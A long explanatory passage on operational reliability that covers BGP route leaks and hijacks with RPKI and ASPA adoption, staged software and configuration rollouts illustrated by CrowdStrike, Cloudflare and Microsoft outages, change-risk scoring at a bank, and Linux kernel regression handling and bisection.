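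The analysis used a network that accepts invalid routes so that researchers can study them. Many other networks never received the leaked routes. Cox had helped protect them by signing ROAs for about 95% of the IPv4 prefixes it announced, which gave them an accurate list to check the extra routes against.

Cox appeared to reject invalid routes from other networks, but it did not apply the same check to its own announcements. A commenter argued that routers could not check a network's own announcements. Geoff Huston replied that a published standard describes how to do it and that almost all router makers reportedly support the standard. He also called "relying on others to clean up your route leaks" poor practice.

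### Cloudflare's leak of 22 January 2026

Operators write most border rules themselves, and a mistake in a rule can cause the leak it should prevent. Cloudflare, which delivers websites through data centres around the world, made such a mistake in Miami. Herdes and Strickx (2026) describe it in *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026*.

Cloudflare had been sending some IPv6 traffic for its Bogotá data centre through Miami. An upgrade made this detour unnecessary, so the company wanted its Miami router to stop announcing Bogotá's prefixes. An automated system deleted the list of those prefixes from nine of the router's export policies, which determine what the router announces to outside networks.

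The deletion looked harmless, but the list was one of two conditions in a rule. Before the change, the rule in effect read:

announce a route if it is internal and on the Bogotá list

Afterwards it read:

announce a route if it is internal

Removing a condition from a rule makes it match more routes. In the router's Juniper software, "internal" covers every route that did not come directly from an outside network. This includes routes that other Cloudflare routers have learned from peers and shared across the company's backbone, the private links between its data centres. The Miami router therefore announced all of Cloudflare's internally shared IPv6 prefixes to the peers and providers there. Cloudflare passed routes from Meta, a peer, to Lumen, a provider, and public records show that Lumen passed them on. The routes' origins were correct, so origin validation could not have stopped this.

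Traffic for other companies' networks then began to arrive in Miami. The link from there to Atlanta became congested, which slowed or lost some traffic for Cloudflare's customers. The router's firewall accepted only traffic for Cloudflare's services and customers and discarded the rest, which peaked at around 12 gigabits per second. The firewall worked as designed, but the other companies' networks lost traffic that would otherwise have reached them by another path.

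The automation ran at 20:25 UTC, and the network team began to investigate at 20:40. At 20:50 an operator reversed the change by hand and paused the automation so that it could not apply the change again. The leak lasted 25 minutes. The faulty change stayed in Cloudflare's code repository for almost another hour, and the automation did not resume on the router until 22:40.

Herdes and Strickx write that the leak was "unfortunately very similar" to an outage in 2020. According to Cloudflare (2020), engineers were trying to move traffic away from a congested part of the backbone near Atlanta. They switched off the list of prefixes in a rule instead of the whole rule. The Atlanta router then sent all its routes to the other backbone routers, with a higher priority than those routers gave to their own local machines. Traffic from across the backbone went to Atlanta and overwhelmed the router.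 Cloudflare's total traffic fell by about half, and the outage lasted 27 minutes.

After the 2020 error, Cloudflare wrote that it had made changes to ensure this could not happen again. It lowered the risk that one location would attract the others' traffic, and it planned to limit the number of routes that backbone routers would accept. But a limit on the backbone does not restrict what a router announces to other companies, and the error had also leaked routes to the outside internet. Cloudflare's report did not mention the leak, though the company later confirmed it, according to *Large Scale Outage Visibility on the Control Plane*.

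After the 2026 leak, Cloudflare began changing its export rules to explicitly reject any route that came from a peer or provider, and adding automatic tests for rules with empty or faulty conditions. It also planned to adopt RFC 9234, a standard that would have blocked the announcement of Meta's routes to Lumen even with the faulty rule in place. By August 2026 it had begun gradually introducing it on its routers.

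### The hijack of August 2026

On 28 August 2026, someone used a false route to take over traffic for Softaculous, a company that makes software for web hosting businesses. The company's servers used addresses that belong to Hetzner, a German hosting company. Virtualizor's *Security Incident* (2026), the disclosure for one of the affected products, reconstructs the attack from public routing data.

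Hetzner normally announced the addresses as part of a /16, a prefix that fixes the first 16 binary digits. At 20:57 UTC, a Romanian hosting company called NexonHost began to announce a /24 inside it. Because the /24 was more specific, routers that accepted the false route sent it the traffic. The path ended as follows:

6204 62390 24940

The last number in the path belongs to Hetzner, which had not sent the announcement. NexonHost is 62390, and 6204 is Zet.net, which carried the route to the rest of the internet. *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor* (Madory, 2026) explains that origin validation accepted the forged route as valid because it met both conditions in Hetzner's ROA, which required Hetzner as the origin and allowed any prefix length from 16 to 24. It is unclear whether an intruder or a NexonHost customer was responsible.

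As the false route spread, it was the preferred route in about 72% of the 368 networks that report to a public archive. The attacker used this reach to obtain a genuine security certificate for Softaculous's domains. Let's Encrypt, which issues such certificates, checks from several locations that an applicant controls a domain. This catches a false route that reaches only some of those locations, but here enough of the checks reached the attacker's server for the application to pass. Some customers' machines then fetched a malicious update. Virtualizor believes there were only a few, but it cannot list them because their requests never reached its own servers. Ipregistry's *A 33-Hour BGP Hijack Passed RPKI, Fooled Let's Encrypt, and Shipped Malware* (2026) notes that the update program did not check a signature on the software itself, a check that would have exposed the fake even on a diverted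 connection.

Hetzner began announcing the same /24 after nearly 12 hours, and the diversion stopped within minutes. Hetzner withdrew its route in the afternoon. The false route returned less than six hours later and continued until Hetzner intervened again the next morning.

Zet.net could have rejected the forged route with an ordinary prefix filter. Ben Cartwright-Cox observed on the operators' mailing list that neither Zet.net's nor NexonHost's registered list of networks included Hetzner, and Nick agreed that the connection looked unfiltered. ASPA could also have exposed the false step from Hetzner to NexonHost, but Hetzner had not published a list of providers. A limit on the number of routes would not have caught one extra prefix, and RFC 9234 would not have caught it either, because the attacker had no reason to mark a forged route.

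A stricter ROA would have made the /24 invalid. The attacker could still have forged a route for the whole /16, but it would have competed with Hetzner's own route and would probably have attracted much less traffic. Madory argues that the certificate tests could then have worked. Hetzner removed the allowance for smaller blocks within days of the attack.

These checks also depend on the provider knowing who its customer is. In July 2025, an attacker used forged documents to impersonate a small internet provider and persuaded a multinational carrier to connect them. The attacker then announced addresses belonging to LACNIC, among others, in bursts of 5 to 20 minutes. APNIC recommends that carriers call the contacts listed in the address registry before they connect a new customer.

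### Signing records and enforcing them

A ROA protects its holder only where other networks reject invalid routes. Networks sign ROAs much more often than they demonstrably enforce them. Smith's *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2025) lists 991,858 IPv4 prefixes on 26 July 2025, of which 552,079 (56%) had a valid ROA, 44% had none, and only 1,476 were invalid. Snijders reports that ROAs covered about 1.82 billion IPv4 addresses by the end of 2025, 10% more than a year earlier.

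Estimates of how many networks reject invalid routes vary widely because networks do not have to disclose whether they do, and researchers have to infer it from how routes and traffic behave. A network that does no filtering can look protected because its provider filters for it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era*, cite measurements ranging from several hundred to just over 3,000 networks, out of about 77,600. Jacobsen, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Drafts*, put the share at about 30%. These counts also don't show how much traffic the networks carry. According to Ipregistry, most large transit providers now reject invalid routes.

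Between April and July 2026, Tian and colleagues traced traffic paths to IPv6 prefixes with invalid routes. Fewer than 10% of the traces led only towards an invalid origin when a legitimate alternative existed, compared with about a quarter when none did. Enforcement therefore seems to have a substantial effect but is far from complete.

The checks on paths are much less common. Only 87 networks had published an ASPA list at the end of 2024, and 556 a year later. By 2 September 2026 there were 2,543, or 2.89% of networks, according to a count by the carrier Hurricane Electric quoted by Ipregistry. Even fewer check the lists. Herdes and colleagues saw 67 of Cloudflare's thousands of neighbours attach the OTC mark over three months in 2026. Several major router makers, including Arista, Nokia and Huawei, did not yet support the mark.

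### Voluntary adoption and faults in the checks

Nobody can compel every network to adopt these measures, and one network's choices affect how well the measures work for others. Herdes and colleagues announced test routes with the OTC mark and found that the mark was missing from about a third of the IPv4 paths they observed. Two very large carriers, Arelion and GTT, appeared on almost all of those paths. Both had configured their routers to remove unfamiliar marks because malformed ones had caused outages. Arelion soon began preserving the mark, but GTT was still removing it in August 2026.

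Partial adoption can also hide an attack from its victims. Suppose a network's provider rejects a false route. The network never receives that route, so its routing table looks normal. The provider then sends the network's traffic along the apparently correct path, but a network further along has accepted the false route and diverts the traffic to the attacker. Chen and colleagues simulated routes across the internet and estimated that such an attack would succeed in 14.1% of the combinations of victim, target and attacker. The same victims would be exposed without validation, but they cannot confirm that they are safe by checking their own tables.

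Operators also have a practical reason to hesitate before rejecting invalid routes, because many come from mistakes in the records. On 30 June 2026, Tian and colleagues found 3,838 IPv6 prefixes with invalid routes. For two-thirds of them, the same network was also announcing a larger block that contained the prefix and whose route was not invalid, which suggests an outdated or overly strict ROA more than a hijack. Rejecting the invalid route in these cases usually leaves the addresses reachable, but perhaps by a slower path. If there is no alternative route, they become unreachable. ASPA carries a similar risk, because a network that forgets to list one of its providers could lose legitimate traffic once others enforce the lists.

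The validators have faults too. Jacobsen and colleagues sent unusual records to the three most popular validators and found 61 inconsistencies in how the programs handled them. They traced 23 of these to flaws in the roughly 50 documents that define RPKI, so programmers could follow the standards and still produce validators that disagreed. Two newly found vulnerabilities were serious enough to be listed in the public catalogue of security flaws. Another problem in the standards had left about 6,000 Amazon prefixes without validation. The program Routinator accounts for 72% of the validators in use, so a single fault in it could affect most of the networks that perform the check. If a validator produces no records, routers treat the routes as unknown and keep accepting them, so the network stays connected but loses its protection against wrong origins.

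## Releasing changes in stages

Operators rely on staged release for most software changes because nobody can list everything a new version will do. They apply a change to a small share of the system first and extend it only while measurements stay acceptable. If the measurements get worse, they roll back to the last version or configuration known to work. They can do this without predicting or understanding the fault.

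Changes deserve this caution because they cause many failures. *Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026), a study of a large bank, reports that Google has attributed roughly 70% of the outages in its live systems to changes.

### A rollout step by step

Cloudflare releases new versions of its software several times a day. Before a release, the team that owns the software has to choose the measurements that will show whether the new version is working, the order and pace of the rollout, and the steps to take if it fails (Cloudflare, *Code Orange*, 2025).

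A team releasing a change in stages decides what counts as healthy before it sees any results. If 0.1% of requests normally fail, for example, it might stop the rollout when the figure reaches 0.2%. A stricter limit catches smaller faults but also stops more harmless releases. Cloudflare lets each team set its own limit, and some choose a stricter one despite the extra false alarms. Teams also choose how long to wait before the next stage.

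Cloudflare first uses the new version for its own employees' traffic, then for some free customers, and then for growing percentages of customers worldwide. At each step, monitoring software compares the measurements with the team's limits. If they fall outside those limits, the software restores the previous version without waiting for approval and can alert the team.

CrowdStrike, an American security company, releases its program code in a similar order, first to its own staff and then to customers who have volunteered as early adopters. Once a version is available to everyone, each customer can keep some machines one or two versions behind. Those machines receive only code that other people have already been running for a while.

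The first users to receive a change take a risk on behalf of everyone else. A company loses less money if the service fails for free customers, so they are a convenient first group, but they may not use the same features as paying customers. A fault in a feature that only large companies buy can therefore pass through the early stages unnoticed.

### How many requests are enough

Suppose a fault makes each request fail with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n requests all succeed is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

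1 − (1 − p)^n

If each request independently has a small probability p of triggering a fault, the chance of seeing the fault at least once in n requests is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For this chance to reach 95%, n has to be about 3/p, because (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn) when p is small, and e^(−3) is about 0.05. A fault that affects one request in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 requests to find with 95% probability. A stage that handles 100 requests a second reaches that number in five minutes, but one that handles a single request a second needs more than eight hours, so a waiting time that suits a busy service can be far too short for a quiet one.

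A single failure is useful evidence only if it stands out from ordinary failures. Suppose 0.1% of requests already fail for other reasons. In 30,000 requests, about 30 would fail anyway, and chance would often move that number up or down by five or six, so the three failures added by the new fault would be hard to notice. In 400,000 requests, about 400 would fail anyway, typically varying by about 20, and the fault would add 40, enough to start being noticeable. The background errors therefore make the test more than ten times as long.

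The formula also assumes that every request is equally likely to trigger the fault. If the fault appears only with an unusual setting that one customer in 1,000 uses, a million requests from 100 customers will probably not reveal it, because it's likely that none of those customers uses the setting. In that case n has to be the number of customers, and the team needs about 3,000.

### Delayed and load-dependent faults

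A program that slowly fills a computer's memory may run normally for days before it crashes, so an hour-long stage will not reveal the problem. Other faults appear only under heavy load. Their probability can be practically zero throughout the rollout and rise sharply later, so testing more requests at the earlier, lighter load would not have revealed them.

Microsoft had a failure of this kind on 12 November 2026, when an outage cut off email for millions of people. Service took almost 18 hours to return to normal, and retries by users' programs delayed the recovery, according to *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (Infoblox, 2026). Microsoft traced the outage to a software change it had begun rolling out in July. *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026) reports that the new version had run worldwide for more than three months without causing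 problems.

The fault caused failures when traffic was heavier and fewer servers were available. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers in an important network gateway stopped responding. Microsoft's laboratory tests had used a different mix of traffic and less powerful machines, but the fault was worse on newer machines with more processing cores. Microsoft executives said each factor might have been easy to resolve alone (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Microsoft outage*).

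Rollback is also harder after such a delay. When a service fails ten minutes into a rollout, the rollout is the obvious likely cause, but after three months engineers have to find the harmful change among all those made during that time.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon program watches for attacks on its customers' computers, and part of it runs inside the Windows kernel. In 2024 the company released new program code in stages, but it had a faster route for Rapid Response Content, files containing patterns of suspicious behaviour for Falcon to look for. It sent these files to customers after automated checks, without trying them on a small group first. CrowdStrike regarded the files as configuration data rather than code, but kernel code read them, so a bad file could crash the computer.

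That February, CrowdStrike had released code to detect a new class of attack. The pattern files for this code were defined with 21 fields, but the code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the mismatch went unnoticed because the last field in every test file contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so Falcon never had to look up the missing value. The first four pattern updates that customers received, in March and April, also had a wildcard in that field, and all of them worked.

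On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more patterns, one of which required a specific match in the 21st field. The program that checked the files before release was designed on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values, so it approved them. On customers' computers, Falcon tried to read the 21st value, which was beyond the end of its list. Windows could not recover from this kind of error in the kernel, so the computers crashed.

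CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) records that the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. These included machines at airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services. CIO Dive puts the losses at more than $5 billion for Fortune 500 companies alone.

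Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of the others crashed again when they restarted, before they could download the corrected version. Staff had to delete the bad file from these machines by hand, and might first need a recovery key if the machine was encrypted. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. By 29 July, the number of Windows machines connecting to the company was back to about 99% of its usual level.

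A small first stage would very probably have exposed this fault. A computer with the new file crashed the next time Windows notified Falcon of a common kind of activity, so p was close to 1 and a few dozen machines would have been plenty. But the monitoring would have needed to count machines that stopped reporting, because a crashed computer may not be able to report an error.

CrowdStrike had relied on a stress test from March, the automated check and the four earlier successes. Those successes were good evidence that patterns with a wildcard in the last field were safe, but the July update was the first without one. The company has since corrected the mismatch and added tests that put a specific value in every field. It now sends pattern files to a small "canary" group first and then to successively larger groups, waiting and collecting measurements after each step. Customers can also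 decide when and where to install the files.

### Changes to Windows after the outage

Microsoft now requires the security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually, monitor the effects and test their incident response. Companies that do not meet these requirements lose their access as partners, a Microsoft executive told CRN (*Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*).

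Microsoft has also developed quick machine recovery, which can send repairs to computers that can't start. It uses the small recovery system that Windows loads after repeated crashes, so staff don't have to visit each machine. Microsoft turns it on by default in the Home edition of Windows 11, but administrators have to enable it in the business editions, even though businesses were the main victims in 2024.

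Security products can now also do more of their work outside the kernel. Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) announced on 17 November that the features Microsoft had previewed the year before were generally available on Windows 11. CrowdStrike plans to support them in Falcon in the first quarter of 2027, but describes them as an addition to Falcon's kernel protection, so some of Falcon's code may well stay in the kernel. Independent specialists interviewed by CIO Dive before the release warned that security software runs more slowly outside the kernel. Malware can also interfere with it more easily there, because both have the same level of access to the computer.

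### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare also had a faster route for configuration than for code in 2025. Software went through the stages described above, while configuration changes reached most servers within seconds. On 18 November, a data file sent by the faster route stopped much of the company's traffic.

The file belonged to Bot Management, a product that uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a request comes from a person or an automated program. The file listed the traits of a request, called features, that the model uses. A database query produced a new version every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it to its whole network so that the model could keep up with attackers.

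Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The query listed the columns of a particular table but did not specify a database. Before the change, it returned columns from only one database. Afterward, it also returned those of an underlying copy in a second database, so columns appeared twice. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software had reserved memory for 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the code's only response was to stop with an error.

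Engineers were introducing the permission change gradually, one part of the database cluster at a time. This did not limit how much of the network failed, because every file went to the whole network, whichever part of the cluster had produced it. If a tenth of the cluster had the new permissions, about one file in ten would be faulty, and each faulty file would disrupt the entire network until a good one replaced it.

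It also made the fault harder to diagnose. The network failed, recovered and failed again, which is unusual for an internal error, so the team suspected a large attack. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which runs outside its own network, went down at about the same time, and some engineers thought an attacker was targeting both.

Eventually the whole cluster had the new permissions, so every file was faulty and the failures became continuous. Engineers spent much of the early investigation on a storage service that was failing only because it depended on the affected software. By 13:37 they were confident that the Bot Management file was the trigger and were working to restore an earlier version. At 14:24 they stopped producing new files, and at 14:30 they sent an old one to the whole network, without having to repair the query first. Most services recovered quickly, and the rest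 were back by 17:06.

The newer version of Cloudflare's software returned error pages. The older version stayed up but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who had chosen to block bots also turned away real visitors. A check that counted only error pages would have missed the older version's failure.

### The outage of 5 December 2025

Cloudflare responded by starting work on releasing configuration changes gradually, but it had not finished when another change caused an outage less than three weeks later. Engineers were trying to protect customers from a critical flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. To inspect more of each incoming request for signs of an attack, they began raising a memory limit in stages from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte.

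While rolling out a larger limit, Cloudflare's engineers noticed that an internal testing tool did not support it. Customer traffic did not depend on the tool, so they turned it off using the system that updates every server within seconds. This triggered a programming error that had gone undetected for many years in the older version of Cloudflare's software (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers had often used the same switch to disable faulty rules, but never on a rule of this type.

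The error affected customers who used both the older software and a particular set of security rules. These customers accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Automated alerts led the company to declare an incident within three minutes, and engineers ended the outage after about 25 minutes by reversing the change.

### Gradual release for configuration

Cloudflare completed its programme of repairs in spring 2026. It held an emergency-access drill, enforced new coding rules and built a system called Snapstone to release configuration the same way as software. A team bundles a setting or data file into a package, and Snapstone applies it in stages, monitors the results and automatically rolls it back if they get worse. Cloudflare says this is now the default for products that handle customers' traffic, although it still allows some internal changes to take effect at once.

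The company also changed its software so that a server that receives a file it cannot use should keep the last good one. If the server has no good file, the software must either "fail open", letting traffic through without the missing function, or "fail closed", blocking the traffic. Cloudflare's teams reviewed each case to decide which was less harmful. Bot Management now fails open, because letting in some unwanted bots does less damage than making a website unreachable. Failing closed would usually be safer for a system that controls access to a company's private network.

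Some services now run as separate copies for different groups of customers. Workers, which runs customers' programs on Cloudflare's servers, has a copy that serves only free customers and receives changes first. In one week in 2026, Cloudflare started more than 50 releases of the Workers software, often before the previous one had reached everyone. Overlapping releases save time, but they can leave customers on several different versions at once.

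Cloudflare expects that its software would now stop the November file after it had affected only a small percentage of traffic, but the company again had one of the year's biggest cloud outages, according to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026). Staging also does little when a change applies to only one important machine. The faulty routing policy of January 2026 affected a single router in Miami, so there was no smaller group to try it on.

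### Approval boards and risk scores

Many organisations have a board of managers or senior engineers approve changes before release, to stop harmful ones. The DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA) programme surveyed software professionals about this practice. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) reported that organisations that required outside approval released changes more slowly and took longer to restore service after a failure, while their changes failed about as often as anyone else's. These are correlations in self-reported data, and organisations with riskier systems may be more likely to set up boards. Even so, the surveys give little reason to expect that an approval board will prevent many failures.

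The Digital Operational Resilience Act, a law also known as DORA, requires banks in the European Union to assess, test and approve changes to their systems. At the Dutch bank ING, a program gives each planned change a risk score from 0 to 100, based on rules about factors such as the change's complexity and the importance of the services involved. People use the score when deciding whether to approve the change.

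Kapel and colleagues tested how well such scores predict serious incidents. They matched 175,000 changes that ING had made between November 2022 and October 2023 against its records of serious incidents and found that about 2.4% of the changes had caused one. They trained three machine-learning models on the first eight months of data, used the next two months to set the warning thresholds, and tested the models on the last two, which contained about 30,000 changes.

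Only 4% of the changes that ING's rules marked as high risk led to a serious incident. For changes flagged by the models, the figure ranged from 2% to 5%, compared with about 2.4% for changes chosen at random. Even the best model therefore did only about twice as well as chance, and reviewers using it would have to examine about 20 warnings to find one harmful change.

Another measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful change receives a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. ING's rules reached 0.55, and the models reached between 0.60 and 0.71.

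Kapel and colleagues present their results more favourably, reporting a "weighted recall" of up to 93% for the models and 56% for the rules. By their formula, weighted recall is the share of all changes that a method classified correctly. Almost all changes are harmless, so a method that never gave a warning would score about 97.6%. Weighted recall therefore does not show how many harmful changes the models caught. The records are also incomplete in places, since the researchers could link an incident to a change only if staff had written down the connection.

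The scores may still help to rank changes, for example by giving the riskiest ones a smaller first stage and a longer wait. Kapel and colleagues recommend using them for ranking rather than for yes-or-no decisions. But they are much too weak to replace staged release, at least at this bank.

### Security updates and the need for speed

The main drawback of staged release is delay. If a rollout has five stages and engineers wait 15 minutes between stages, the last customers receive the change an hour later than they could have. This hardly matters for a new button on a website, but if the change defends against an attack already under way, those customers are exposed for another hour. CrowdStrike argues that its pattern files have to keep pace with attackers, and Cloudflare gave the same reason for distributing its Bot Management file so quickly.

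Yet each company's largest outage came from an ordinary change, not an emergency measure. CrowdStrike released the July file as part of its regular operations, to collect information about possible new attack techniques. Cloudflare's November file was a routine refresh. Cloudflare did face an emergency in December, but it released the protective change in stages, and the outage came from a separate change that turned off an internal tool. The company has since concluded that near-instant deployment is "rarely necessary".

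A short first stage would also have added little delay in these cases. The faulty CrowdStrike file crashed computers almost immediately, and Cloudflare's automated tests detected the November failure within minutes of the first errors. If each company had released its file to a small share of machines and waited ten minutes, it would probably have caught the problem before releasing the file to the rest.

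Operators still need a fast way to undo harmful changes. In December, Cloudflare's correction reached the whole network within about a minute because it used the same instant system as the faulty change. If every correction had to pass through the normal stages, some customers would wait longer for their service to return. Restoring a configuration that worked an hour ago is usually safer than introducing a new one, so it can reasonably move faster. Emergency switches, like the one that started the December outage, need more care because engineers seldom use them and may not have tried them in every situation.

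## Finding and undoing harmful changes in Linux

Other people own the computers that run the Linux kernel and decide when to upgrade them, so its developers cannot release a change to a few machines, watch the measurements and withdraw it if it causes problems, as Cloudflare and CrowdStrike now do. The developers often learn about a fault only when a user complains. They therefore test each version in public before release and promise users that an upgrade will not break anything they rely on. When an upgrade does break something, they search the history of changes for the one responsible and usually fix or remove it.

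### From patch to release

A change begins as a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove. The author posts it to a public mailing list for comment and signs it off, taking responsibility for it. CNX Software's *Linux 7.0 Release* (2026) describes Linux's new rules for AI-written code. Authors may use AI tools, but they have to name them in an "Assisted-by" tag and review the code themselves, and only a human can sign it off.

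If the subsystem's maintainer accepts the patch, they add it to their own copy of the source, called a tree. The integration tree linux-next regularly combines these trees so that developers can find conflicting changes before Torvalds merges them. According to rules quoted in *Policy regarding linux-next only changes* (Handa, 2026), patches in linux-next should already have passed review and testing and be ready for the current or next merge window.

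*-next status as at v7.1-rc5* (Brown, 2026) reported that on 25 May 2026 linux-next contained 7,258 changes that were not yet in Torvalds's version. Mark Brown, who was running linux-next, was using three-day-old copies of three trees because the latest copies had problems. One was the network file server's tree, which he held back only because its maintainers had built it on the file-system tree, which had a fault. That July, Tetsuo Handa, a kernel developer, complained that some patches in linux-next did not compile, or crashed the kernel when someone displayed a file. Brown replied that developers have to make a reasonable effort to test their work, and that a tree can lose its place in linux-next if it breaks things badly and its owner is not attentive enough.

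After each release, Torvalds accepts new work during a merge window of about two weeks. The window for version 7.2 closed on 28 June 2026 with 13,412 changes, according to LWN's *The rest of the 7.2 merge window*. He then publishes a release candidate roughly every week, accepting mainly fixes, until he considers the version ready. The whole cycle for 7.0 took nine weeks.

Greg Kroah-Hartman and other stable maintainers then copy selected fixes into the released version, which is called backporting. Most stable series are maintained only briefly. Kroah-Hartman ended the 7.1 series with version 7.1.13 in September 2026 and told its users to move to 7.2. Some longterm series receive fixes for years, but users of the other series have to keep accepting thousands of new changes to keep getting security fixes.

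Version 7.0 of the Linux kernel had 14,251 changes from 2,362 developers, 489 of them new to the kernel. Corbet (2026) found in *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* that 54% of the changes had a reviewer's tag and 9.4% had a tester's tag. The shares of changes that were actually reviewed or tested are probably higher, since people do not always add the tags and maintainers also look at what they accept. But reviewers and testers cannot check every combination of hardware and software, and users find many of the remaining faults.

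### The "no regressions" rule

The Linux kernel's first rule of development forbids regressions. The kernel documentation's *Reporting regressions* says a regression occurs when an application or practical use that ran well on one kernel works worse, or not at all, on a newer one with a similar configuration. A Wi-Fi driver that becomes much slower counts, but a 5% slowdown in a narrow speed test probably does not, unless a broad test also slows by more than 1%.

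Torvalds introduced the rule about two decades ago, after changes to the code that puts laptops to sleep and wakes them kept fixing one machine and breaking another. Developers could not tell whether they were improving the kernel overall or just moving the faults around. Under the rule, a change that fixes one machine but breaks another does not count as a fix.

Torvalds has also applied the rule to changes that contained no mistake. In 2019, just before a release, he removed a change that worked as intended and made the kernel's data transfers more efficient, because it exposed a bug in an unrelated area that made a user's upgrade fail. The Linux kernel documentation's *Handling regressions* quotes his explanation that "we revert based on user-reported _behavior_", whether or not the change caused the bug or altered a documented interface.

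People can therefore apply the rule without understanding the whole kernel. They need to show that something worked on the old version and fails on the new one, but they do not have to determine whether the program used the kernel correctly or which component is at fault. In 2019, Torvalds could restore the user's machine before anyone had repaired the underlying bug.

Developers who judge a change by what users notice can miss some harm. Torvalds has compared a regression to Schrödinger's cat, in that developers can treat it as if it did not exist when it affects no real work and nobody sees it. That is sensible for an obscure change in output, but the rule gives little protection against a new security hole, which can leave every program running normally until an attacker finds it.

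The rule has a few exceptions. Developers may break something if they cannot close a serious security hole any other way. They may also drop support for hardware that survives only in "attics and museums". The rule does not cover separately distributed drivers that rely on the kernel's internal interfaces, because developers change those interfaces freely. If a useful new feature is likely to break a few programs, developers can add it but leave it off by default.

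### How quickly developers should fix a regression

The documentation sets target times, which start when someone has identified the change responsible.

| Type of regression | Target for a fix in the main version |
|---|---|
| Severe, or affecting many users | Two or three days |
| Already in a recent release | By the Sunday after next |
| Other regressions | Within three weeks, or one or two weeks later if users can easily live with the problem |

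In January 2026, Torvalds asked for harmful changes to be resolved faster, suggesting a week as the general rule once the cause is known. If there is no obvious fix, he favours reverting the change and rethinking it. The author can submit a corrected version later, and in the meantime users aren't asking the maintainer for a fix every day.

Reverting is easiest soon after the change. Suppose a release candidate contains a faulty change and a useful feature built on top of it. Developers can remove both before the release. Once the version is out, other programs may start to use the feature, and removing it would then cause another regression. Testing release candidates can catch the fault while the change and the feature are still easy to remove.

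According to the documentation, developers fix nearly all regressions whose cause someone has reliably identified, but it gives no figures. Developers also don't always follow its guidance. Thorsten Leemhuis, the volunteer who tracks regressions for the project, sees more disputes over them than most. When he proposed adding more of Torvalds's statements to the document, he explained that developers often questioned its guidance or "plainly ignored" it (Leemhuis, 2026).

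### Searching 15,000 changes in 14 tests

The usual way to find the change responsible is bisection. Suppose version A works, version B fails and 15,000 changes separate them. The user builds the kernel as it stood halfway between the two and tests it. If it fails, the harmful change is in the first half, and if it works, the change is in the second half. Each test halves the number of candidates, leaving about 7,500, then 3,750, then 1,875.

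A binary search among n candidate changes takes log2(n) tests, rounded up. Searching 15,000 changes therefore takes 14 tests, and searching a million takes only 20. If each build and test takes half an hour, a user can search the 15,000 changes in seven hours without knowing the code.

Git, the program that stores the kernel's history, chooses the version to test at each step. The history has many parallel branches, so Git picks a version that divides the remaining candidates as evenly as possible. The user can skip versions that don't compile or start, but the search may then end with a few suspect changes instead of one. Bisection depends on a record of separate changes, which a trained AI model does not have.

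Users often have to do this work themselves because many faults appear only with a particular combination of hardware, firmware and software that the developers do not own. The documentation asks developers to help these users.

### When bisection gives the wrong answer

Bisection needs a failure that the user can reproduce, a test that reliably separates good kernels from bad ones, and a single change that caused the failure.

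The search requires a reliable test, and intermittent faults make the test unreliable. Suppose a faulty kernel crashes in only 80% of test runs, and seven of the 14 versions tested contain the fault. The chance of recognising all seven is 0.8^7, or about 21%. If the user misses one, the search continues among changes made after the one that caused the fault, and so identifies the wrong change. If the user instead calls a kernel good only after three clean runs, the chance of missing the fault falls to 0.2^3, or 0.8%, for each faulty kernel, and the search succeeds about 95% of the time.

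For a fault that appears in one run in ten, the user would need 47 clean runs before accepting a kernel as good, to keep the same 95% chance. The search would then take about 400 runs instead of 14. For faults that are hard to reproduce, the documentation suggests that users team up to narrow the range.

When a failure comes from an interaction between changes, bisection may not locate the bug. In the 2019 case, an old bug did no visible harm until a harmless change exposed it. Bisection in such a case identifies the later change, because the failure first appears there. This is enough to decide what to revert, but it does not show where the bug is. Two branches can also work separately and fail when Torvalds combines them. For example, one might rename a function while the other adds a call to it under the old name. The search then ends at the merge, although no individual patch is faulty.

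If two changes cause the same crash, a search for the cause finds only one of them, and the machine keeps crashing after that change is reverted. So before blaming an author, it is worth removing the suspected change from the latest kernel and checking that the crash stops. This check also catches many cases where an intermittent fault has led the search to the wrong change.

### Syzbot, KernelCI and regzbot

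Automated testing finds some faults before users do. Google's syzbot has tested Linux continuously since 2017 by fuzzing, which means running large numbers of partly random inputs, in this case sequences of system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. It keeps sequences that reach code it has not run before and varies them further. Syzbot checks for crashes, internal warnings and similar signs of failure, so nobody has to specify the correct result for each input.

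Syzbot emails each new bug to the relevant developers. While the bug is open, syzbot adds any similar crash to the same report. According to Google's documentation, it closes the bug only when the fix has reached every version it tests, and can then report a similar crash as a new bug. The public list of these reports, *syzkaller-bugs*, held 16,821 conversations in March 2026. This gives an idea of how much syzbot produces, but it is not a count of bugs because conversations can also concern patches or duplicates.

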